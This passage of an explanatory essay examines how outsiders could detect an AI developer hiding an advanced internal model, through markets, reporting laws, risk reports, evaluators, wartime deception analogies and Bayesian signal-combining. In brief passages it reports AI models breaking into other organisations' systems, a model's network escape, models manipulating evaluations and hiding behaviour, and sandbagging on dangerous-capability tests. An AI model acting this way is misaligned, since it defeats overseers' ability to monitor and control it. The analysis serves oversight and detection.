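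Employees could also trade in other companies' shares, for example by buying a chip supplier or betting against a software company that the hidden model might put out of business. This can also be illegal. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at a drug company, liable for insider trading because he used confidential news about his employer to bet on a competitor. Regulators can get brokers' records and look for such trades, but the public sees only the prices.

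### Prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet on events such as the date of a model's release, and AI insiders have apparently used them. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, which company policy forbids. In December 2025, an account called AlphaRaccoon on the betting site Polymarket reportedly won about $1 million by predicting which people Google would name as the year's most searched. Other users suspected that a Google insider ran the account.

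The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates these markets and can punish people who trade on information they have misappropriated. Enforcement is harder on foreign sites where people bet with cryptocurrency without giving their names. Some of these sites make bets public, so outsiders can look for new accounts that stake large sums on unlikely outcomes.

However, a prediction market can pay out only on an event that outsiders can verify, and a hidden model doesn't produce one. An insider could bet that the developer would release nothing by a certain date, and would win as long as the secret lasted, but people who expected an ordinary delay would make the same bet. Even if a large, well-timed bet showed that an insider knew no release was coming, that person might know only that the model had failed its safety tests.

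## Statements made under a legal duty or a public promise

Prices and bets give outsiders only hints, but an official with the right legal powers can question a developer directly. Where no official has such powers, the developer can stay silent without consequence. A developer with a legal duty to report a model must either disclose it or break the law by omitting it or giving a false answer.

A legal duty to report makes concealment riskier, but a determined developer can still break the law. A developer that does so risks fines. Lawyers, safety staff and executives also have to prepare each report, so more people know when one is false. A missed deadline is also easier to interpret than silence when no report is due.

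### Reports to governments

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws in California, New York and the European Union, and a proposed US federal law, treat models that developers use only internally. The table gives the main terms of the three enacted laws as they apply to the largest developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
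|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later |
| Training operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Developer's yearly revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Any |
| What the authority gets on an unreleased model | Summary of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Summary of risk from internal use, every three months | General safety framework, reports of serious incidents |
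| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public gets | Nothing | Nothing | A summary of the framework at most |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers models used only inside the company. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use of its frontier models". The state must keep these summaries confidential, and citizens can't get them through a public-records request.

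Developers also have to publish a report on each new model, but only when they deploy it, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 or more legal texts on AI and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. Under California's narrower definition, a hidden model would never trigger a public report.

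The hidden project in the reference scenario would easily pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, since 100,000 H100-equivalents perform that many in about 17 days at the speed assumed earlier. The revenue threshold leaves a bigger gap, because a company that sells nothing doesn't count as a large developer. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model of that size, it probably wouldn't have to send California summaries of the risks from using it internally, however capable the model was.

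Even a large developer could comply without revealing much. The summaries concern catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits unsupervised, or a loss of control. A developer doesn't have to include test scores or compare the model with its competitors' products. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no specific standards for what developers disclose. Kwon and Casper add that the state receives no underlying data and has no independent way to check the summaries. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define that term.

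SB 53 forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. A developer that falsely denied having a better model might argue that the denial was about ability, not risk. The fine is also tiny compared with the cost of the hidden project, which is $1 million every five hours at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. A developer would have more to fear from other consequences of exposure, such as a wider investigation or much stricter laws.

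The duty to report accidents is narrow too. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody or causes a catastrophe. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Partly because of these conditions, the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable.

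Federal secrecy could override all of this. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, so if the federal government wanted a model kept secret, the developer might lawfully tell California nothing.

New York's rules on internal use are nearly identical. Developers have to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Davis Polk. They also have to register with the state, but the register will list companies, not models. The RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, as quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A model built and used entirely in California would fall outside it.

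Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028, which could make up for the lack of checking in the other two states. Auditors who compare a company's list of models with its computing records could notice that a model is missing from the list, but they may never learn what the company's chips are running if they check only whether it follows its written safety procedures.

### The European rules

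The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret. Its duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a company places a model on the European market, which never happens with a hidden model. Kwon and Casper describe another way the act could apply. It also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. Under the same recital, some purely internal uses are exempt, but models with systemic risk, the most powerful class, should always be covered.

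The act would therefore probably cover a hidden model that staff used in Europe, though Kwon and Casper say key boundaries are untested. A developer whose staff used the model only in the United States would have a much better defence.

The most useful requirement about internal use is in the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories must describe how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. But this description is part of a detailed report due only when the model goes on the market, so the authorities would get it too late. The EU's main advantage is the size of its fines. A fine of 3% of sales would be about $1.1 billion for a company with sales of about $37.5 billion, the figure implied by Anthropic's share price. That is more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

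### Better questions

Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in the proposed federal law. Officials could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first need to know which developer to ask. With a famous company, they would know whom to ask but not which model to ask about. They could instead ask the company to list every model above a certain size that it has trained, released or not. An incomplete list would be plainly false, which a vague summary of risk rarely is.

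Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should reveal, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed questions. Developers would report what share of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models, how many employees have access to those models, how long the models work without human direction, and how they score on tests of AI research and programming. Developers would report new scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

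Some of the answers would fill gaps in the other evidence. The share of computing would help account for compute, and the number of employees with access would show how many people could leak. Charnock and colleagues accept that some of this is commercially sensitive and would give the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Their list would still depend on the developer admitting the model exists.

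### What shareholders are entitled to know

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added another set of duties. American securities law requires a company to answer the questions on the official forms without omitting facts that would make its answers misleading. It doesn't require the company to publish everything investors would like to know. These duties concern material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

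No form has a specific entry for unreleased AI models, but a prospectus or annual report has to describe the business, its main risks, and any trends known to management that are reasonably likely to materially affect results. If a hidden model were about to make the company's products obsolete or sharply change its costs, the company might have to disclose that effect. But it could probably report the spending as research and the savings as a benefit of "internal AI tools", without revealing how good the tools were. It can also usually leave out test results, technical methods and plans for models it doesn't intend to sell.

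The law treats silence and lying very differently. Basic, an American manufacturer, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, then announced one. Shareholders who had sold too cheaply sued. The Supreme Court explained in 1988 that silence isn't misleading unless a company has a duty to speak. Basic could therefore have refused to comment, but a false denial could be fraud. A listed AI company can likewise answer "no comment" when an analyst asks whether it has a far better model, but a false "no" would be legally risky. This makes a listed company's denial better evidence than a refusal to comment, which many companies give to every rumour.

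Investors are also more likely to sue over hidden dangers than hidden successes. People who buy shares in a company with a secret, valuable model have little to complain about when it is revealed. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, they may lose money and can argue that the prospectus should have warned them.

Anthropic's prospectus had roughly 100 pages on risks. TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* reports that they disclosed break-ins by four of the company's models into other organisations' systems, and attempts by some models to manipulate evaluations and hide their behaviour. The company had good reason to describe these as past events, because in 2021 an American appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for presenting a security risk as hypothetical after Google had already found the flaw. Readers can therefore compare successive filings for places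 where "could" has become "has". A new admission might point to an undisclosed accident, but an ordinary developer could have had the same accident.

### Model 2

Developers also promise to disclose things that no law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, and these reports come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and covered two internal models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, the company's strongest announced model, and Model 2 was somewhat better.

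Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for programming, work by AI agents and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models it didn't intend to sell. If that is common, the existence of an unreleased model is very weak evidence alone of a secret breakthrough.

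The report gave outsiders two different measures of Model 2's lead. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the model was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer that wanted to seem less advanced could publish only the first figure without writing anything false.

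Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models, so even an honest report could understate a lead. But it judged Model 2's improvement to be smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 therefore had a modest lead, and Anthropic withheld it without hiding its existence.

The report also contained embarrassing facts, which makes the rest more believable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse. However, a developer could disclose smaller failings while hiding one very large secret.

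A developer could conceal capabilities without making false statements, either by limiting its reports to models on sale or by mentioning an internal model but redacting its scores and the extent of its use. Anthropic has already reported on unreleased models, so readers would notice if its next report left them out. They would have no earlier report to compare against for a company that had never covered such models.

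Even if the developer keeps its promise, its reports may not reveal a new model for months. The August report covered events only up to 15 July. If the next one came six months later with the same delay, a model that staff began using on 16 July might not appear for about seven months.

Such a promise is probably unenforceable. SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety framework they publish under the law, but Anthropic uses a separate document for that framework. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that this document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could stop reporting on internal models without breaching the framework that California enforces.

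OpenAI's disclosures are less regular. On 18 November it revealed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because of its research model's network escape on 20 September, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). If OpenAI had left out the dates of the pause, few outsiders would have noticed, because no scheduled report was due to include them.

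### Outside evaluators

Outside reviewers can test a developer's claims, but only as far as their access allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's report can't discover a model the company left out of it.

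Outside reviewers have less evidence to assess when a model is unreleased. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have convinced it that the risk was very low. METR also considered evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. A hidden model would have no customers or independent testers to produce such evidence.

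In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Closer access has already proved useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

To find a hidden model, an evaluator would need to see which jobs run on which chips. A developer with something to hide could keep evaluators away from one team or cluster and cite security as the reason. It could also insist on a veto over what they publish, or end the arrangement.

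How much a clean report should lower suspicion depends on the evaluators' access, as some made-up figures show. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a developer is hiding a model. Evaluators with complete computing records would find and report a hidden model 80% of the time, and would wrongly report one 1% of the time. A clean report would then lower the 5% to about 1%. If the developer chose what the evaluators saw, and they would find a hidden model only 10% of the time, a clean report would lower it only to about 4.6%.

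Evaluators can help outsiders by stating what they were allowed to see, as METR did at the top of its October review. If they do so in every review, readers will notice when access shrinks. Reduced access could have an innocent cause, such as tighter security after an accident, but it would be a good reason to ask what the evaluators can no longer see.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

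Signing the accord is almost worthless as evidence, because a developer with a hidden model can sign as easily as an honest one. The auditor's findings could be better evidence, but an auditor who reports only to the company's board might know all about a hidden model while the public knew nothing. A developer could also keep its model secret by narrowing what the auditor examined while keeping the accord's public features, such as the committee. A government that wanted the model kept secret would have little reason to object.

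## Misdirection, and how to combine the signals

A developer that wants to hide a model from its auditor can limit what the auditor sees, and it can also use misdirection, which means showing outsiders something false. There is no confirmed case of an AI developer using misdirection to hide a model, so the best evidence on how it works comes from war, where governments have since made many of their files public.

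### Confusing people and misleading them

In 1982 Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, divided the subject into hiding the real and showing the false. A deceiver can hide something real by making it invisible (masking), making it look like something else (repackaging) or burying it in confusing information (dazzling). A deceiver can show something false by copying a real thing (mimicking), making up a new one (inventing) or drawing attention elsewhere (decoying). EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, summarises Whaley's theory, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) recommends his six methods to naval planners. A developer that stays off leaderboards and stops publishing papers is using only one of the six, masking.

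*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) sorts deceptions by their effect on the victim. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the victim unsure which of several things is true, so they wait or spread their forces thinly. Misleading deception makes one false conclusion so attractive that the victim commits to it. The US Army still uses this distinction, and an Army manual quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* (2019) describes a misled commander as "especially certain and very wrong".

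Germany misled Stalin this way before it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. It couldn't hide the troops gathering on the border, so it passed them off as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before attacking. That idea seems to have started as an ordinary rumour, which the Germans noticed and encouraged.

Most targets of deception are less certain than Stalin was and make some preparations for other possibilities, so a plan to mislead them often only confuses them. That may be enough for a developer hiding a model, because a regulator who can't tell which of five stories is true will probably wait for more information.

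### The army in Kent

In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy but wanted Germany to expect the main attack at the Pas de Calais, the part of France closest to England. In Operation Fortitude South, they invented a force to threaten Calais, the First US Army Group, which was supposedly assembling in Kent under General George Patton. The Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available for the invasion and pretended to have about twice as many. According to The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*, one aim was to keep as many German forces as possible around Calais for at least 14 days after the real landing.

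Germany had three main ways of finding out what was happening in England, which Ricklefs, in *Fortitude South*, describes. The Allies fed all of them:

| German channel | What the Allies fed it | Why Germany couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Air reconnaissance | Dummy tanks, landing craft, oil depots and airfields | The German air force could fly few missions over England |
| Spies | False reports from double agents | Britain controlled the German agents in the country |
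| Radio interception | Messages imitating an army as it assembled | Only aircraft or spies could have shown that the army was missing |

The Allies also used real attacks and troops to support the false story. They bombed the Calais area more heavily than Normandy. When they sent a sick German general home from captivity, they drove him through the real invasion force and told him he was near Dover. He accurately reported seeing a large army but placed it in the wrong county.

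The most successful double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He claimed to run a network of 27 sub-agents, all of them fictitious (Tavares, 2001, *Operation Fortitude*). According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, Garbo and his British handler sent more than 500 messages to German intelligence in Madrid in the first half of 1944. An Allied planner wrote that year that an enemy acts only when a second source confirms the first. Garbo's fictitious sub-agents could serve as the second and third sources, even though they added no new observations.

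Garbo's reports also discouraged Germany from looking for better evidence. MI5's *Agent GARBO* cites the official history's conclusion that the Germans in Spain got so much information from his network that they stopped trying to send new spies to Britain.

The Germans had clues that they were being deceived. Their pilots recognised and avoided nearly all the fake airfields. Just after midnight on 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo transmitted for two hours, long enough for British direction-finding vans to locate a real spy. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the historians Ben Macintyre, who thought the length of the message should have made the Germans suspicious, and David Kahn, who wrote that the risk Garbo seemed to be taking convinced them it was important.

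German intelligence was also poorly organised to catch the mistake. Its agencies competed with one another and had few outside checks, and spymasters' pay depended on how well their agents seemed to perform. The British were reading coded German messages, so they could see which stories the Germans believed and change the rest.

Germany didn't let any of its army at Calais move to Normandy until 28 July, 52 days after the landings. Fortitude doesn't fully explain the delay, because Hitler already expected an attack at Calais, where the crossing is shortest. Roger Hesketh, who helped run the operation, warned against overrating it, since deceivers can believe they caused events that they didn't.

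Two less successful deceptions help explain why this one worked. In 1943 the Allies pretended to be about to invade France, and Germany largely ignored them because its analysts thought the forces in Britain were too small. In the Mediterranean, some German agents remained outside British control and kept reporting what they saw and heard, which made deception there much less precise. Daniel and colleagues conclude that Britain almost completely controlled what Germany could learn in England.

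### What misdirection could look like at an AI company

No AI developer has that much control. A developer decides what appears in its test reports, research papers and press statements, but not what appears in the electricity company's bills or a hacked company's logs. A regulator would come closest to repeating Germany's mistake if it received long, regular reports from a developer and stopped looking for its own evidence.

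Publishing understated results would be the most direct form of misdirection. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that this is technically possible by getting language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. It is conjecture that a developer would do this to hide a model. A developer might not need to alter any scores, because it could publish only the least impressive of its real ones, as Anthropic could have done with Model 2.

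Passing a hard test is stronger evidence of ability than failing it is of inability, because a system can fail on purpose but needs the ability or outside help to pass. A correct proof that solves a famous problem therefore raises an observer's estimate of a developer's AI capability a great deal, while a mediocre score should hardly lower it if the developer has a reason to look mediocre.

A developer could also present a weaker model as its best. Outsiders could test that model thoroughly and get accurate results, but they would be measuring the wrong model. In Whaley's terms, this is a decoy. This scenario is conjecture, but the deception would take very little effort, since the developer would only have to keep selling its existing product and call it the state of the art.

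Innocent explanations are harder to judge, because most of them are true. A developer could attribute its spending to a failed training run, or say that several researchers had left to start a company. The US Army gave a false explanation of this kind for the Trinity test. There is no documented case of an AI company inventing one to conceal a model.

A false story still has to fit everything else outsiders know. Daniel and colleagues cite a deception expert who thought a good false story should be 80% to 90% true. The story also has to change as the facts do. For example, a developer that blamed a late model on a shortage of chips would have trouble explaining why it had just rented thousands of them to a rival.

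### Leaks that nobody believes

A developer could also spread false leaks. If people often heard false claims that a company had built something astonishing, they might ignore an employee who said the same thing truthfully. Rumours about unreleased models are already common, and many are wrong, but there is no good evidence that a developer has spread them for this purpose. A developer might not need to, because hobbyists, investors and people seeking attention already spread them.

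Wartime experience suggests that people are bad at telling false leaks from true ones. Daniel and colleagues describe a survey of ten cases in which one side obtained a spectacular piece of intelligence about the other. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients believed all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine leaks because they seemed too good to be true. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and only the plants had been carefully prepared to seem plausible.

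Being more suspicious doesn't solve this problem, because a suspicious analyst rejects true reports as well as false ones. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach* concludes that collecting more intelligence and staying alert to deception are often not enough.

### Pretending to be ahead

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do, and there is much better evidence that they do so. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

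In a milder case the same month, Meta, a frontier developer, advertised the high Arena score of an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it wasn't the one people could download. The ordinary version ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Meta's announcement did call the tuned version experimental, but Arena changed its own rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

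States exaggerate their capabilities too. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same heavy bombers past foreign observers more than once. American analysts predicted a much larger bomber fleet than the Soviets ever built, and in 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That summer, American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields, and the photographs showed few of the bombers. Unlike the air show, the photographs came from a source that the Soviet Union didn't control.

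When ordinary developers exaggerate, they help any developer that has a hidden model. If half the industry hints at secret breakthroughs, outsiders learn almost nothing from such a hint, and even a careless true remark sounds like marketing. A company's capacity still limits how far it can credibly exaggerate, for the same reason that the 1943 invasion threat failed. A start-up with a few thousand chips would struggle to convince experts that it had trained a model far beyond OpenAI's.

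### How a fake weakens a signal

Faking pulls a signal's likelihood ratio towards 1 by making the signal common where there is no hidden model.

Take the earlier example of a leaked document, with a 20% chance of surfacing if there is a hidden model and a 1% chance if there is none. Now suppose that pranksters or deceivers also produce convincing fakes about both kinds of company at the same rate. With these invented numbers, a document has the following effect on an observer who starts with a 5% suspicion:

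| Chance of a fake in a year | Chance of seeing a document if there is a hidden model | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1% | 20 | 51% |
| 10% | 28% | 10.9% | 2.6 | 12% |
| 50% | 60% | 50.5% | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 92% | 90.1% | 1.02 | 5.1% |

A genuine leak is equally likely in every row, but fakes make it harder to recognise. Even a fairly low chance of a fake causes most of the drop in the ratio, which falls from 20 to less than 3 when that chance is 10%.

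Planting false signals works only if they also appear at companies that have nothing to hide. If only developers with hidden models planted false stories, anyone who recognised a planted story would have strong evidence of a hidden model. A deceiver therefore benefits from behaviour that is already common, such as vague boasts, routine delays and departures for "personal reasons".

Slow changes can have the same effect without anyone lying. In February 1942 two German warships sailed through the English Channel undetected because Germany had increased its jamming of British radar so gradually that the operators had got used to it. Similarly, if AI companies publish a little less each year and use a little more of their computing power internally, secrecy that would once have been striking starts to look normal. Outsiders can partly guard against this by comparing a developer with its own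 record several years earlier, as well as with its competitors today.

### Multiplying the ratios

Most signals of a hidden model are weak, but several together can be strong evidence. An observer can multiply their likelihood ratios if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is a hidden model, seeing one signal doesn't make another more or less likely.

Suppose outsiders notice four things about one developer in the same year. The figures are invented:

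| Signal | Chance if there is a hidden model | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained compute | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Tighter secrecy | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A cluster of departures | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Financing without a product | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

The four ratios multiply to 9. An observer who starts with a 5% suspicion has odds of 1 to 19, which become 9 to 19, or about 32%. No single signal would have raised the suspicion above 10%.

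But a single event could easily cause all four. After a serious security incident, a company might isolate thousands of its machines, restrict what staff can discuss, lose several researchers who disagreed with its response, and raise money while its next product was on hold. An observer who multiplied the ratios would count that incident four times.

A few incidents are enough to spoil the calculation. If the four signals were independent, all four would appear at about 2.9% of developers with a hidden model and 0.32% of those without one. Suppose that each year 1% of developers of either kind also have an incident that produces all four signals. The two chances rise to about 3.9% and 1.3%, so the joint ratio falls from 9 to about 3. The ratios for the individual signals hardly change, so an observer who studied each signal separately would not notice the problem.

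With a joint ratio of 3, the observer's suspicion of a hidden model rises from 5% to only about 14%. If the observer knew that such an incident had happened, the four signals would add nothing, because the incident would produce them whether or not a hidden model existed.

Now suppose an outside organisation finds a break-in on its systems, traces it to the developer, and has logs showing an ability that no public model has. The ratio for this evidence is 10, which allows for some mistakes by the investigators. Combined with the joint ratio of 3 for the four other signals, it gives odds of 30 to 19 and raises the suspicion from 14% to about 61%, a larger effect than those four signals have together.

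These results depend heavily on the suspicion an observer starts with:

| Starting suspicion | Four signals, common cause (3) | Four signals, independent (9) | Common cause plus log (30) | Independent plus log (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 23% | 48% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 61% | 83% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 88% | 96% |

Two reasonable people could agree on every ratio for the same evidence and still end up at 23% and 88%, because they started from different judgements about how common hidden models are. There are no confirmed cases to base that starting figure on.

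Small errors in the ratios also compound. If the four signals were independent, ratios of 1.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.2 would multiply to about 3.2 instead of 9 and raise the suspicion to only about 15%. Ratios of 3, 2, 3 and 2 would multiply to 36 and raise it to about 65%. Nobody knows the ratios well enough to rule out either set. The log's ratio is uncertain too. If the four signals share a cause, a ratio of 3 for the log would put the suspicion at 32%, and a ratio of 24 would put it at 79%.

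Observers must also count evidence that points the other way. Suppose the developer in the example was renting out a large share of its chips. An earlier example assumed this was one-sixth as likely at a company with a hidden model as at one without. The 61% probability of a hidden model would then fall to about 21%. Someone who searches for 20 signs, finds four and reports only those four will greatly overstate the case. The American and British agencies did something like this before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they gave too little weight to empty sites.

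### Who recorded the evidence

Garbo's network had 27 invented members and one real source, so a German analyst who multiplied 27 likelihood ratios, as if the members were independent sources, would have become almost certain of something false. Someone assessing AI companies could make the same mistake. Ten employees who attended the same presentation are closer to one source than to ten, and so are ten news articles that repeat one anonymous post.

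Suppose one report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 5% suspicion to about 14%. Three independent reports of that strength have a combined ratio of 27 and raise it to about 59%. If the other reports only copy the first, the suspicion stays at about 14%, however many there are.

Records kept by different organisations are also harder to fake. To disguise a large project, a developer might have to mislead its electricity supplier, cloud provider, lenders and auditor, and keep the false versions consistent. In the Mediterranean, a few agents outside British control were enough to make deception unreliable. An outsider looking for a hidden model should therefore usually prefer one more record from another organisation to ten more from the developer.

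But separate records protect only against fabrication. The electricity supplier, the cloud company and the lender can all accurately record a busy data centre that is only repeating a failed training run. Observers therefore need signals that have different innocent explanations as well as different sources. A victim's log adds so much in the worked example because someone outside the company recorded it, and because neither a security scare nor a failed training run explains an ability that no public model has.

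Even that combination isn't proof, because an unusually skilled team using a public model might be responsible, or the investigators might have blamed the wrong company. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker from its logs alone. Until investigators know who was responsible, a log may show that someone has a hidden model but do little to implicate any particular company.

### What a false alarm costs

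Hidden models are probably rare, so even a good warning system would raise many false alarms. Suppose 5% of developers have a hidden model, and the system raises an alarm for 80% of them and 10% of the other developers. Among 1,000 developers, 50 would have a hidden model, and the system would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the other 950, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how people respond to it. A confidential question from a regulator takes a few days of lawyers' and engineers' time. A public accusation could move a listed company's share price, and might lead competitors to spend more and take greater risks to catch up with a model that doesn't exist. Repeated false alarms would also make officials and the public less willing to listen to the next one.

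The cost of a false alarm can be set against the harm that a correct one would prevent. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability of a hidden model, B is the harm that acting would prevent if there is one, and C is the cost of acting if there isn't. This is the same as acting when p is greater than C / (B + C).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each action would prevent 20 units of harm. If asking for the developer's computing records does 1 unit of harm when there is nothing to find, the request is justified at any suspicion above about 5%. The four signals in the worked example would justify it even if they shared a cause. An intrusive inspection that does 10 units of harm when there is nothing to find needs a suspicion above 33%. The four signals don't raise suspicion that far even if they are independent, but adding the victim's log raises it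 well above 33%. A forced halt that does 40 units of harm when there is nothing to find needs a suspicion above 67%, so it wouldn't be justified at 61%.

A cheap request for records can also be worthwhile because it produces new evidence. If the records account for the missing compute and an independent engineer confirms them, suspicion falls. If the developer refuses or its records contradict the cloud company's, officials have a better reason to pay for an inspection.
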